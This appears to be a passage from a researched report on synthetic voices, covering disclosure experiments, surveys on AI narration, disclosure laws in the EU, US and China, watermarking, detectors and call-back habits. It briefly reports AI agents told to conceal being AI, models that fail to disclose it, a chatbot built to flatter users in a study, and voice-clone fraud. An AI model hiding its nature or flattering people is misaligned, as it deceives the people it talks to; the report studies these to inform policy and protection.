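The freight experiment has all four versions that the formula needs, with interjections and fillers together as the feature.

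| Outcome | Added by humanlike speech, undisclosed | Added by humanlike speech, disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Responded | 7.3 points | 12.9 points |
| Willing to take the load | 13.3 points | 14.2 points |
| Shared information | 8.6 points | 10.5 points |

Disclosure didn't weaken the effect of humanlike speech on any of the three outcomes. Xu and colleagues treat drivers' readiness to share information as a sign of trust, and humanlike speech made drivers about as willing to share when they knew they were talking to a machine. Saying "um" and "well" is fairly harmless in a call about a load of plastic pellets, but a fraudster seeking a bank password would want the same effect.

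The cloned voice in Schanke's game seems to behave the same way, though players had no reason to regret trusting it because the AI always kept its promise to roll. If the payoffs were close to the original ones, joining earned players an average of $10, compared with $5 for staying out, so a disclosure that scared them off would have cost them money.

Purchases fell 80% in the loan calls after disclosure, but customers were turning down what Choi and colleagues call an attractive offer, and they would presumably have turned down a bad one too. In signal detection theory, this is a change in bias. Protecting customers would be closer to increasing their sensitivity, so that they turned down more bad offers without turning down more good ones. None of the phone experiments included bad offers, so they can't show whether disclosure does that.

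Two recent experiments with written chatbots come closer to testing whether disclosure protects people. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,800 people who had been in a dispute with someone discussed it with a chatbot instructed to treat their conduct as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner saying "This chatbot is AI, not human", and others saw a warning that it was sycophantic, with or without an explanation of the harm this can do. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not its influence on them, which the researchers measured by how right people felt and how willing they were to make amends.

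*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots that tried to change people's minds on a British sample. It compared an EU-style "AI-generated" label with a notice that the chatbot intended to persuade. Disclosing that intent reduced persuasion.

The sycophancy warning also told people what the chatbot was doing, but it didn't help. Perhaps people can brace themselves when they know someone wants to change their mind, but have no wish to resist when they hear that they were right. That is only a guess, because the two experiments differed in topic, measure and wording. Both suggest that "this is an AI" is the wrong warning for some kinds of manipulation, because the danger comes from what the system is meant to do.

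The equivalent for Schanke's game would be a notice that the voice imitates the player's own. Players learned only that their partner was an AI, which didn't explain why it sounded so agreeable. Nobody seems to have tested the fuller notice with a cloned voice, whether it copies the listener or someone the listener loves.

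## Surveys and audience research on AI narration

Unlike a driver who may lose work by hanging up on a voice bot, someone who dislikes an audiobook's narrator can pick another book. Publishers, broadcasters and advertisers therefore want to know whether people will choose to listen to synthetic voices, and whether they will mind learning that a voice is synthetic. Most of the evidence comes from surveys that these industries ran or paid for. Many people object to AI voices when asked about them in general, and fewer object after hearing one, though part of the change comes from how researchers asked.

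### Opinions before hearing a voice

*Two-Thirds of US Podcast Fans Would Sour on an AI Host Swap* (Coats, 2026) describes a survey by Edison Research, a US audio research company, in which 66% of weekly US podcast consumers said they would feel deceived, upset, sceptical or betrayed if a favourite host became an AI. That total combines reactions as different in strength as scepticism and betrayal. In June, Edison Research (2026) reported that 62% of weekly podcast consumers saw AI as a threat to the credibility of podcasts.

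Radio Ink's *Edison’s Evolving Ear Finds Limits to AI Acceptance in Audio* describes listeners who said they would feel "cheated" or "robbed" to learn that a host was AI, even if the voice had fooled them. It also cites a finding by Sounds Profitable, a podcast-industry organisation, that 47% of listeners would be less likely to stay with a favourite podcast that introduced AI voices. An academic pilot survey of 61 Australians, described in ADM+S's *New research reveals Australians’ concerns about authenticity and trust in Voice AI* (2026), found similar worries about authenticity, so industry questionnaires can't be the only cause of these responses.

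The podcast questions are about losing a particular host, whom a fan may have listened to for years. A synthetic narrator of a new thriller, by contrast, usually doesn't replace anyone the listener knows.

People also can't say reliably how much AI audio they have already heard. Edison Research's *Is AI the Newest Talent in Podcast Narration?* (2025) reports that 22% of weekly podcast consumers in 2025 said they had listened to a podcast with an AI narrator. Sounds Profitable's annual survey also asks about other media. It covered more than 5,000 Americans in 2025, according to the company's *Audio Primes 2026 Downloadable Report* (2026). Coats's *Study* (2026) reports that only 10% of recent AM/FM radio listeners said they had heard fully AI-generated content on the radio, the lowest share among 17 media. Such figures leave out AI voices that listeners took for human and include human voices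 that they took for AI.

### An AI cast against one human narrator

In May 2026 Edison, now part of the survey firm SSRS, played excerpts from a new science-fiction thriller to 1,005 American fiction audiobook listeners. Spoken, a company that sells AI narration, paid for the study. Edison randomly assigned listeners to hear either a professional human narrator or a version in which Spoken's software gave each character a different AI voice, with no human editing. Listeners did not know during playback whether the narration was human or AI.

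Before hearing anything, 31% said they were likely to listen to an AI audiobook. After hearing an excerpt, 65% said they were likely to listen to one that used Spoken's narration. The increase suggests that many people expect AI narration to sound worse than it now does, but the question also changed, from AI audiobooks in general to a product they had just heard. The release on SSRS's site gives no before-and-after figures for the people who heard the human narrator, so readers can't tell how much answers change simply because people are asked about AI audiobooks twice.

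| | AI cast | One human narrator |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable overall | 61% | 53% |
| Rated narration quality highly | 66% | 60% |
| Found it engaging | 58% | 49% |
| Thought the narration was human | 61% | 65% |
| Likely to buy, after learning which it was | 46% | 49% |

With about 500 people in each group, these differences have a margin of error of about 6 points, or slightly more after weighting. The AI cast's leads on favourability and engagement are probably real, its lead on quality is borderline, and the other two gaps could be due to chance.

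The share of listeners who thought the narration was human gives a d′ of about 0.1, the same as for the clones in Lavan's first experiment. Edison's opening question about AI audiobooks may have made listeners suspicious, since about a third of those who heard the human narrator did not think the narration was human.

Spoken calls the two purchase figures "statistically comparable" and concludes that AI narration faces no commercial barrier. Hill, in *Fiction audiobook consumers prefer AI to human narration … sometimes, in certain ways*, was skeptical of that phrase. The phrase is fair, but it doesn't support the conclusion, because the margin of error allows for a loss of about 9 points as well as a gain of 3. The AI cast also led by 8 points on favourability before people were told it was AI, and trailed by 3 on purchases afterward. Disclosure may have eliminated the lead, or people may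 like some narrations without wanting to buy them. Edison could have tested these explanations by asking half of the AI group about buying before telling them.

The larger problem is that one recording used several AI voices and the other a single human voice, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from AI and how much from the number of voices. Hypothetically, separate character voices might raise favourability by 12 points, whether the performers are human or AI, while AI voices lower it by 4. An AI cast would then beat a lone human narrator by 8 points, as it did here, but a human cast would beat the AI cast by 4.

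Listeners rated the human narrator higher for plain exposition without several characters, which suggests that the use of several voices may have affected the ratings. Of the frequent audiobook listeners, 81% said they were interested in hearing a distinct voice for each character. Separating the effect of AI narration from that of using several voices would take two more recordings, one with a human cast and one with a single AI voice. The academic audiobook experiment, which compared a single human narrator with a single AI narrator, found only very small differences.

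Spoken's comparison is still the practical one for a publisher who can't afford a human cast. But it suits Spoken's product, as does the choice of character-driven fiction, where a cast can add the most. Spoken's chief executive and an Edison vice president have since presented the results together, and the invitation in SSRS's *The Edison Results Roundtable* calls the results the publishing industry's "black & white to color" moment.

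### Radio listeners and the reveal

Crowd React Media, the research arm of Harker Bos Group, ran a cleaner comparison in May and June 2026. Radio Ink's *Study* reports that 1,326 weekly radio listeners aged 18 to 45 heard two short spots, a promotion for a gas-card giveaway and a Mother's Day reminder. Half heard a professional voice actor, Neil Wilson, and half heard an AI voice read the same scripts. Of those who heard Wilson, 59% thought the voice was human, compared with 55% of those who heard the AI. Edison's study also found a four-point gap.

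The two versions scored about the same on credibility, energy and likability. The only significant difference was that 33% found Wilson funny and 26% found the AI funny, in a spot built around a joke. The test used only one actor and two scripts, so another pairing might give different results.

Crowd React then told people what they had heard and asked whether knowing this changed their opinion. It also asked everyone how they would feel about a radio station that used AI voices.

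| | More favourable | Less favourable | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clip, after learning the voice was human | 48% | 4% | 48% |
| The clip, after learning the voice was AI | 25% | 20% | 55% |
| A station that uses AI voices | 21% | 33% | 47% |

(The "no change" figures for the clips are what remains after the other two.)

Listeners reported warming to the human voice much more than they reported cooling towards the AI one, though asking people whether their opinion changed encourages them to report a change. Their reactions also depended on what they were judging. Slightly more listeners warmed to the AI clip than cooled towards it, but clearly more said they would think less of the station than said they would think better of it. In experiments, Schilke and Reimann found a similar negative reaction to people and firms that disclosed using AI.

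In the written comments, one person who had heard the AI said, "It feels like the station is lying to listeners." Radio Online's *Study* summarises the negative comments as more about trust, authenticity and the replacement of human talent than about the quality of the voice. Others were impressed, and one accepted AI for short commercials but not for an on-air personality. Podcast fans say something similar about their hosts.

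Surveys offer support both for using AI voices and for avoiding them. iHeartMedia, which promises listeners that its stations are "Guaranteed Human", cites its own finding that 90% of consumers want media made by real people. According to *iHeart Launches Anti-AI “Guaranteed Human” Campaign* (Venta, 2025), the campaign grew out of a study the company had released a month earlier. Crowd React found that 44% felt positive about AI voices in advertising and media and 26% felt negative. These findings can both be true, because people may want human-made media in general and still not mind an AI voice reading a gas-card promotion.

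### Advertisements

Studio Resonate, SiriusXM's in-house audio agency, worked with the neuromarketing firm CloudArmy to compare human and AI voices in advertisements. The participants, 1,300 Americans according to the marketing site ContentGrip, heard advertisements for invented brands in finance, healthcare and soft drinks. The human and AI voices were matched for gender and ethnicity. Human voices scored 23% higher on trust.

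In a follow-up, the researchers told participants to expect AI voices, although many of the advertisements still had human ones. Trust fell by 27%, as much for the human voices as for the synthetic ones. If the two tests are comparable, believing that a voice was AI reduced trust at least as much as the synthetic voice itself did. ContentGrip gives no baseline, so the 27% fall could be from 60 points to 44 or from 10 to about 7.

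Participants could not tell the AI voices from the human ones. About 60% said they could confidently tell them apart, but their accuracy was 50%. Even so, they had responded better to the human voices when nobody mentioned AI.

Studio Resonate has a commercial interest in both human and AI voices. It sells human-led advertising, and SiriusXM has announced a service that lets advertisers use AI replicas of consenting voice actors under the agency's supervision.

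Nwankwoala and Scroope's *AI Voices in Audio Ads* describes a smaller study for the advertising group WPP, in which 55 people listened to clips in simulated living rooms in Chicago, New York and Austin. Synthetic voices matched human ones on brand engagement and purchase intent, but participants rated advertisements higher when they believed the voice was human. Even if everyone heard both kinds of voice, a study of 55 people would often miss effects smaller than about 0.4 of a standard deviation. The higher ratings are also ambiguous, because people may decide that a voice is human after finding it warm.

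### Wording a disclosure

The most detailed research on how to word an AI disclosure covers written news. *How AI disclosures in news help — and also hurt — trust with audiences*, from Trusting News, describes a test in which ten newsrooms in the United States, Brazil and Switzerland labelled real stories they had used AI on and linked each label to a survey. Of the readers who responded, 42% said the label made them less likely to trust the story, and 30% said it made them more likely to. Because these readers were volunteers, who probably felt more strongly than most, Trusting News and Benjamin Toff of the University of Minnesota also ran two experiments with paid online participants.

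In one experiment, 3,995 people read a story from an invented news organisation. Some saw no label, some saw a label saying that no AI was used, and the rest saw a label disclosing AI, with varying detail about how and why the newsroom had used it and whether a person had checked the result. Labels disclosing AI for transcribing interviews or analysing documents lowered trust by a small but significant amount. More detailed AI labels raised confidence in the organisation, but never to the level found with no label or one that ruled out AI. People who knew the most about how journalism works reacted worst to the labels, but they were also among those reassured by the extra detail.

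The other experiment, with 2,008 people, used stories from Swiss Info and USA TODAY. Labels on AI translations made virtually no difference to trust, and labels on AI summaries made no significant difference. More than 80% of people noticed a label beside or below the article, compared with 44% for a label that appeared only on mouse hover.

Little of this research concerns audio. Some of the newsrooms used AI to make podcasts, but all five uses in the experiments involved written stories. The finding that detail reassures people may not apply to audio, because listeners have to sit through a long spoken label that readers could skip. The closest audio equivalent of a label that people must look for is the small print on an audiobook's page in an online shop.

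### How audiobook shops label synthetic narration

Audiobook shops mostly put their AI narration labels in the book's listing. On Audible, the narrator field reads "Virtual Voice", according to Audible's *Listen to titles with virtual voice*. However, ACX, Audible's route for independent producers, still barred AI narration in early 2026 (The New Publishing Standard, 2026). Apple requires descriptions of its digitally narrated titles to open with a set sentence saying the book is "narrated by a digital voice based on a human narrator".

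Spotify asks authors to tick a box when they upload a synthetic narration, then adds a notice to the description, according to its *Digital voice narration*. ETCentric's *Authors Can Use ElevenLabs Audiobook Narration for Spotify* quotes the notice as "this audiobook is narrated by a digital voice". Kobo allows AI narration if the publisher labels the voice "synthesized", according to *The State of AI Audiobooks in 2025*.

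None of these three terms contains the word "AI", and nobody seems to have tested what buyers take them to mean. The trade has suggested plainer ones. The Audio Publishers Association's *AI NARRATION NAMING Guidelines for audiobooks* (2024) recommends that the narrator line distinguish a generic "AI Voice" from an "Authorized Voice Replica" of a named person who has given permission. It also recommends that publishers consider using the label once AI has produced more than 10% of a voice. Audible and Kobo both contributed to the guidelines, which are voluntary. Publishers are responsible for declaring what they used, so a shop that relies on their declarations will miss any AI narration they don't declare.

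### Buying, finishing and coming back

Listeners in the Spoken study said they would buy, but they did not spend any money. They also heard only excerpts. A voice that is pleasant for a few minutes may become monotonous over the hours a novel lasts, or listeners may stop noticing it. None of these studies followed listeners through a whole book or tracked whether they came back for another.

Figures on real behaviour are scarce and hard to interpret. *The State of AI Audiobooks in 2025* counts more than 40,000 AI-narrated titles, up from about 1,600 in 2023, but this measures publishing and doesn't show how many people finish the books. Cox (2026), in *Who is Narrating the Future?*, describes a Frankfurt Book Fair white paper that found growing but still cautious use by the audio industry.

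The broadcaster Entravision credited an AI co-host with a 75% rise in one Los Angeles station's weekly audience among Hispanic men aged 25 to 54 between March and April 2026. But the co-hosting began in 2025, so its start can't easily explain a one-month jump the following year.

Audiobook shops are better placed to find out, because they can see which titles customers finish, return or follow with another by the same narrator. A shop would have to randomly offer customers either a human or a synthetic narration of the same book, and label both honestly. Comparing titles labelled as synthetic with the rest wouldn't be enough, since publishers tend to save human narrators for books they expect to sell.

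## Disclosure laws measured against the evidence

Audiobook shops mostly decide for themselves how to label AI narration, but the European Union now sets disclosure rules for companies whose AI talks to people there. China and some American states also have rules. These laws give honest callers a clear duty and regulators something simple to check. They do much less against fraud, because fraudsters won't comply and the person who answers the phone usually can't tell that the call should have included a notice.

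### The European Union

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026. For live conversations, it requires providers to design their AI systems so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the start of the first interaction. A provider is the company that develops an AI system and markets it under its own name.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), this means a spoken statement at the start of a phone call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A tone alone or a vague word like "assistant" isn't enough. The freight bot that introduced itself as "intelligent customer service" and then as "the dispatcher" would probably not have met this standard. An agent must also say that it is an AI whenever someone asks or seems confused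 about it, and it must name the person or company it acts for.

One notice at the start is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier conversations, such as those about money, health or complaints, and with vulnerable people. Providers may omit the notice if it is obvious that the speaker is a machine, meaning that an average listener would have almost no doubt. This exception doesn't cover systems open to the general public, including children and older people to whom it may be less obvious. A lender with a robotic-sounding caller, like the one Choi's team studied, would therefore probably still need a notice.

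For recordings, the duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI professionally. Deployers must disclose "deep fakes", which the Commission defines broadly. The voice need only belong to someone who could plausibly exist, so a generic synthetic voice can qualify, like a voice clone, if listeners would wrongly take the recording for authentic. One of the Commission's examples is a podcast in which cloned voices of the regular presenters discuss the news. AI voices for fictional characters in an audiobook don't count if nobody is deceived about who is narrating. In evidently artistic or fictional works, deployers can disclose a deep fake in a way that doesn't spoil the work, but this applies to advertisements only in some cases.

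Deployers can follow the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which about 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, according to the Commission. Signatories put a short spoken disclaimer at the start of an audio deep fake, repeat it where appropriate in long or live audio, and add a visual label if there is a screen. They may replace the words with a distinctive sound if they also teach the public what it means. So a sound can be enough for a recording but not for a phone call.

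Providers must also mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it. Signatories to the code put a digitally signed note in the file's metadata and an inaudible watermark in the sound, and offer a free tool that detects both. An amendment to the Act, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply with the marking duty. It did not delay the duty to tell people that they are talking to AI. Unrecorded live speech may not need marking if marking isn't technically feasible and the listener knows the voice is AI.

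The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower. Anyone can complain to the national authority. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.

National law can go further. France makes it a crime to spread an AI-generated imitation of an identifiable person's words without consent unless the artificial origin is evident or expressly disclosed, according to DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026).

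Researchers may still run experiments in which people don't know whether they are talking to AI, because the Act exempts systems used solely for research. The exemption ends once a company also uses the system for business, so a lender in the EU probably couldn't repeat Luo's experiment, in which some customers never learned that the caller was a bot.

### The United States

The main federal rule on AI voices in phone calls concerns consent, not disclosure. Under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, a caller needs the recipient's prior consent to play an "artificial or prerecorded voice" on a home line, with some exceptions. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that "artificial" includes AI-generated voices. Telemarketers therefore need written consent to use them, even if a live person controls the voice (Inside Global Tech,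 *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies*, 2024).

AI voices in robocalls remain legal for callers who meet the conditions, although the FCC's press release (2024) said the agency had made them "illegal". The law firm Wiley's *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024) corrects the press release on this point. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 per call, or up to $1,500 if the violation was deliberate. In 2025 the Supreme Court held, in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson*, that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's interpretation of the Act in such lawsuits. A court could therefore disagree with the FCC about AI voices, although a synthetic voice seems to be clearly "artificial".

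The FCC proposed a disclosure rule later in 2024, in *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls*. Callers would have had to say at the start of each call that they were using an AI-generated voice. According to Manatt's *FCC Proposes AI Regulations*, people with speech or hearing disabilities who use AI to make calls would have been exempt from the restrictions on artificial voices unless they were marketing something. The FCC doesn't seem to have adopted the proposal, and its robocall proposals in 2026 have been about phone carriers.

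Some states do require disclosure, but their laws leave gaps for synthetic voices. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It applies only online, so it doesn't cover ordinary phone calls. Since 2025, another California law has required a live person to introduce any automated call that plays a recorded message, ask whether the recipient agrees to hear it, and say if the voice is AI. The fine is up to $500 per violation. This law suits a recording like the Biden message better than a voice agent, which arguably plays no prerecorded message.

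California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect on 2 August 2026, applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. Their makers must hide a mark in the images, video and audio the systems produce, offer users a label that people can see or hear, and provide a free detection tool. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

New York's law on synthetic performers, in force since June 2026, requires a conspicuous notice in advertisements that show AI-generated people, but it exempts audio advertisements, where listeners can judge only by the voice. New York also requires AI companions, which simulate a personal relationship, to tell users at the start of a conversation and every three hours afterwards that they aren't talking to a human. Its older law on automated calls requires the message to state who is calling and why, but not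 whether the voice is synthetic.

### China

China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that generate synthetic speech must add a label that people can hear or see on screen, and a hidden label in the file's metadata. The audible label can be a spoken notice or a rhythm, placed at the start, the end or a suitable point in the middle. The accompanying national standard sets the rhythm as short-long, short-short (Morse code for "AI"), which listeners will hear only as beeps unless they have learned what it means.

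People who post synthetic content must declare it, and platforms must look for the hidden labels and warn their users. The measures set no fines of their own, so the authorities punish violations under other laws.

| Rule | Live calls | Recordings | What listeners are told | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, AI that talks with people | Yes | No | Spoken notice at the start and when asked | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
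| EU, deep fakes | Not the main target | Yes | Audible disclaimer at the start | The same |
| EU, hidden marks | May be exempt | Yes | Nothing, unless they check the file | The same |
| US federal phone rules | Yes | Recorded calls only | No AI notice, but the caller needs consent | $1,500 per call in private lawsuits |
| California, automated calls | Unclear for voice agents | Recorded calls only | Announcement by a live person | $500 per violation |
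| California, AI Transparency Act | Unclear | Yes | Hidden mark, with an optional label | $5,000 per violation per day |
| New York, synthetic performers | No | Not audio advertisements | Nothing in audio | $1,000, then $5,000 |
| New York, AI companions | Companions only | No | Reminder at the start and every three hours | $15,000 per day |
| China | Unclear for phone calls | Yes | Spoken notice, rhythm or on-screen label | Set by other laws |

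### Checking compliance

Customers can usually tell when a company breaks consumer law, because the parcel doesn't arrive or the bill is too high, but they may not notice a good synthetic voice. They will also suspect real people, since listeners in the recent tests mistook 28% to 44% of human clips for synthetic ones. If only a small share of callers are AI, most complaints about undisclosed AI will be about human callers, and a regulator that relied on complaints would waste much of its time.

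Regulators have better options than judging a voice by ear. They can phone the company and ask whether they are talking to an AI, read the instructions the company gave its agent, and check recordings of the agent's calls. Under the EU rules, the provider is responsible however its customers use the system, so a company that sells voice agents can't leave disclosure to its customers, some of whom will write "Never say you are AI" into the instructions.

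Providers can't leave disclosure to the model, since even the models in *RealityTest* that disclosed most reliably sometimes didn't clearly say they were AI when nobody had told them to hide it. Providers can easily guarantee the notice at the start, because ordinary software can play the same sentence on every call. Ensuring that the model answers truthfully every time someone asks is harder, so providers will probably break that part of the EU rule more often by accident.

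Fines may not be enough to make every company comply. A small company with a turnover of €5 million faces a maximum EU fine of €150,000. If its undisclosed sales calls earn €250,000 a year in profit, and a notice would cut that by four-fifths, as in Luo's loan experiment, disclosure would cost it €200,000 a year, more than the maximum fine. Hiding the AI might still be unprofitable, because authorities can fine a company more than once and exposure could drive away customers.

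### What people infer when there is no notice

Most honest companies will probably comply with disclosure laws, and people will get used to hearing notices. They may then start to assume that a voice without a notice is human.

The best evidence for this comes from news headlines. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues showed 5,271 people true and false headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. People who saw these warnings rated the unmarked headlines as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. In a second experiment, the researchers asked people which headlines they would share. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. People could then no longer take a missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the story.

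Nobody seems to have run this experiment with voices, and a notice that a voice is AI is weaker than a warning that a story is false. The closest evidence is Jakesch's experiment on Airbnb profiles, which suggests that people compare labelled items with unlabelled ones.

People who infer from the lack of a notice that a phone caller is human would often be right. Imagine 1,000 calls, of which 100 use a synthetic voice, five of them for fraud. With no disclosure law, 90% of callers are human. Now suppose a law leads 90 of the 95 honest AI callers to disclose. Of the 910 calls without a notice, 900, or 98.9%, come from humans. But those 910 calls still include the five fraudulent ones, so the risk of fraud on a call without a notice rises slightly, from 0.50% to 0.55%.

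Regular disclosure notices could make people too trusting. A listener who detects synthetic voices as well as the 2026 game's players did, and who doubts 2 in every 100 human callers, catches about 13% of synthetic ones. If the notices led that listener to doubt only 1 in 100 human callers, they would catch about 8%. Disclosure by honest companies would then have made the remaining fraudulent callers harder to spot, though the listener would lose little protection because they already missed 87% of synthetic callers.

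For recordings, the absence of a label is weaker evidence that a voice is real. EU deployers need not label audio made before August 2026, and the Act doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms that someone who clones a politician's voice and posts the clip on social media in a personal capacity has no duty to label it. The exclusion doesn't cover activities that regularly make money, so a career fraudster does have a legal duty to label fakes.

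### When to tell people

In Luo's study, loan customers bought about 80% less when they heard the disclosure notice first, and the drop was smaller when it came later. The Chinese rules allow the label to come at the end of a recording, where it harms the caller least but is also least useful.

A notice just before the customer agrees to buy would still let them refuse. But by then they have spent time on the call and perhaps shared personal details, and they may resent not being told earlier that they were talking to a machine. No phone experiment has measured whether customers told partway through a call come to distrust the company. The EU rule avoids late disclosure by requiring the notice at the start, though some people will hang up before hearing an offer they might have liked.

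The freight calls suggest that an early notice loses less business than the loan figure implies. Most of the drivers who left on hearing it would probably have turned down the load anyway, and the notice saved them time.

Companies in the EU can soften an early notice, because the rules fix its timing and basic content but not its wording. An automated caller could say in one sentence that it is an AI, which company it represents, why it is calling and how to reach a person. Grabe and Lübke have registered an appointment experiment in which some customers hear how the AI benefits them. It should show whether this kind of explanation keeps people on the line.

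### For and against mandatory notices

The simplest argument for a mandate is that people have a right to know whether they are talking to a person, just as patients have a right to know who is operating on them. This argument holds whether or not the notice leads to better decisions. Many people seem to want disclosure, judging from the podcast listeners who said they would feel cheated by an undisclosed AI host. Critics can fairly reply that people often don't care who tells them their parcel is late, but a notice on such a call takes only about two seconds, and requiring it on every call avoids arguments over which calls matter.

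A notice also lets people refuse machines they don't want to talk to, as some of the freight drivers did. Consent rules like the American one do this more directly, since the machine may not call without permission. But that consent is often hidden in a form the customer filled in months earlier, while a notice at the start of the call gives them a choice when they need it.

Disclosure laws can also make prosecution easier. To prove fraud, a prosecutor has to show intent to deceive, but someone who fails to make a required disclosure has broken the rule whatever they intended. The New Hampshire robocall shows how useful simple offences can be. The FCC fined Steven Kramer $6 million for falsifying the number that appeared on voters' phones, not for imitating the president. In 2025, a jury acquitted him of New Hampshire charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate.

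Most phone fraudsters are harder to find than Kramer was, so a disclosure law is harder to enforce against them. Someone who steals people's savings from abroad is already committing a serious crime and won't be deterred by a fine for failing to mention AI. The law is more useful against companies that can be traced, including those that sell voice agents without adequate safeguards.

Critics also say that mandates punish honest users of synthetic voices, and the evidence partly supports them. Many customers in Luo's study turned down an attractive offer once they knew that a bot was making it. Customers lose out if prejudice against a voice leads them to refuse a good offer. But the decision is theirs, and a company has no claim to sales that depend on customers not knowing who is calling. A universal rule also reduces the disadvantage of disclosing, because a company no longer loses customers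 to rivals that don't disclose, though it still loses some to rivals with human callers.

The objection is stronger for people who use a synthetic voice because they have lost their own. A label that makes listeners trust them less would add to their disability. The EU exempts speech from assistive technology from hidden marking if the technology only carries a person's own words, and people who use it in private life don't have to label it. The FCC's proposed exemption had a similar aim. Rules that lack such an exemption should add one.

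Another complaint is that people who see too many notices stop taking them in. This is the "banner blindness" the Commission itself warns of. A spoken notice is harder to skip than a banner, but someone who starts a podcast halfway through, or hears only a clip of it, will miss a notice at the start. Nobody has measured whether people who hear the same sentence at the start of every call stop noticing it. If they do, the notice would no longer help them, but honest companies would also stop losing business because of it.

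The most serious objection to disclosure laws is that disclosure doesn't protect people from manipulation. It didn't reduce the influence of humanlike speech in the freight calls or, apparently, of the cloned voice in the investment game, and banners on a flattering chatbot didn't reduce its influence either. A label that discloses only the artificial voice also doesn't tell people about the manipulation.

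A notice that discloses an intent to persuade might work better, because the one label that reduced persuasion told people that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. The EU's requirement that agents name whom they act for is a small step in this direction, since "I'm calling for a lender" reveals something about the caller's motives. Some techniques should be banned instead. The AI Act already prohibits AI systems that use manipulative techniques to cause significant harm, and the Commission stresses that disclosing that a system is AI doesn't by itself make it lawful.

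The case for a notice at the start of live calls is therefore fairly strong, though the notice should not be expected to stop fraud or manipulation. The case is weaker for recorded fiction, where a label changes ratings little and listeners have little at stake.

### Checks by carriers

Phone carriers can act against a fraudulent call without knowing anything about the voice. In the United States, they use a system called STIR/SHAKEN. The carrier where a call starts attaches a digital signature showing how well it knows the caller and whether the caller has a right to the number. The receiving carrier checks the signature and can block the call or display a warning.

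This addresses one part of the family scam. In the CISPA study, the calls persuaded people by combining a cloned voice with a trusted number. If fraudsters couldn't fake the number, they would have to use the grandchild's cloned voice from an unknown number and explain why.

The signature is only as reliable as the carrier that adds it. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the fake Biden calls, had given them the highest level of assurance, and paid $1 million to settle the FCC's case. In an April 2026 statement, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that some carriers still don't do enough to vet their customers (Carr, 2026). The same month, the FCC announced a vote on proposals to make carriers check the companies that pass them calls, and to remove from American networks those that enable illegal robocalls (FCC, 2026).

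Even perfect signatures would only show that a caller has a right to the number. A fraudster can rent a number legitimately or use a stolen phone.

### Hidden marks and detection software

A detected watermark is good evidence that speech is synthetic, because genuine speech shouldn't contain one. A missing watermark is much weaker evidence that speech is genuine, because a fraudster may have damaged the watermark or used a system that never added one. The EU rules also apply to open-source systems, but nobody can add watermarking to copies people downloaded years ago.

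Someone with a suspicious recording also has to know which company's detection tool to try. Signatories to the EU code have promised a shared method for detecting watermarks by 2 February 2027, but until it is in place, each provider can use its own. If each of the 138 systems in the 2026 listening game had a separate tool that wrongly flagged one genuine recording in 1,000, someone who checked a genuine recording with all of them would have about a 13% chance of at least one false alarm.

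Such tools are little help to someone on a live call, who can't upload the conversation to a website while it is still going on.

Forensic detectors look for traces that synthesis leaves in the sound, so they don't need a mark. The program in the 2026 game was right 94.5% of the time on clips that people found much harder. But such programs often fail on synthesis systems they weren't trained on. In *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022), Müller and colleagues tested a dozen detectors on recordings of celebrities and politicians collected online, and some performed up to 1,000% worse than they had on the standard research data. The experts who drafted the EU code judged that forensic detectors were not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements, and allowed providers to restrict the results to verified experts.

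When synthetic calls are rare, most of a detector's warnings can also be wrong. If 1 call in 100 were synthetic and a phone's detector were right 94.5% of the time about both kinds of voice, then in 10,000 calls it would catch about 95 synthetic voices and wrongly flag about 545 human callers. Only 15% of its warnings would be correct, and users would soon learn to ignore them. For nine in ten warnings to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one human caller in 1,000. It would also have to listen to every call, which many people would not accept.

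A warning that a voice is synthetic would not show that the call is a fraud, since it would also flag a clinic's AI receptionist. The FCC (2024) asked for information on technology that could alert people to both AI-generated and unwanted calls, and an alert for unwanted calls is closer to what people need.

### Calling back and family passwords

The most reliable protections available now do not depend on judging the voice. A person who gets an urgent request can hang up and call the relative, bank or employer on a number they already have. Calling back works equally well against a crude imitation, a perfect clone and a skilled human impostor.

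Calling back works best as a habit whenever a caller asks for money, a password or a security code, because it then requires no ability to detect synthetic speech. People who call back only when a voice sounds wrong will miss most good clones. Such requests are rare enough in most households that the habit takes a few minutes a year.

Fraudsters invent reasons not to hang up and call the relative back, such as a broken phone, an arrest or a kidnapper listening in. The real relative may also not answer, which makes the emergency seem more believable. Politeness can make hanging up harder too, especially when the caller seems to be a boss. Wenger's students noticed an odd voice but kept quiet to be polite.

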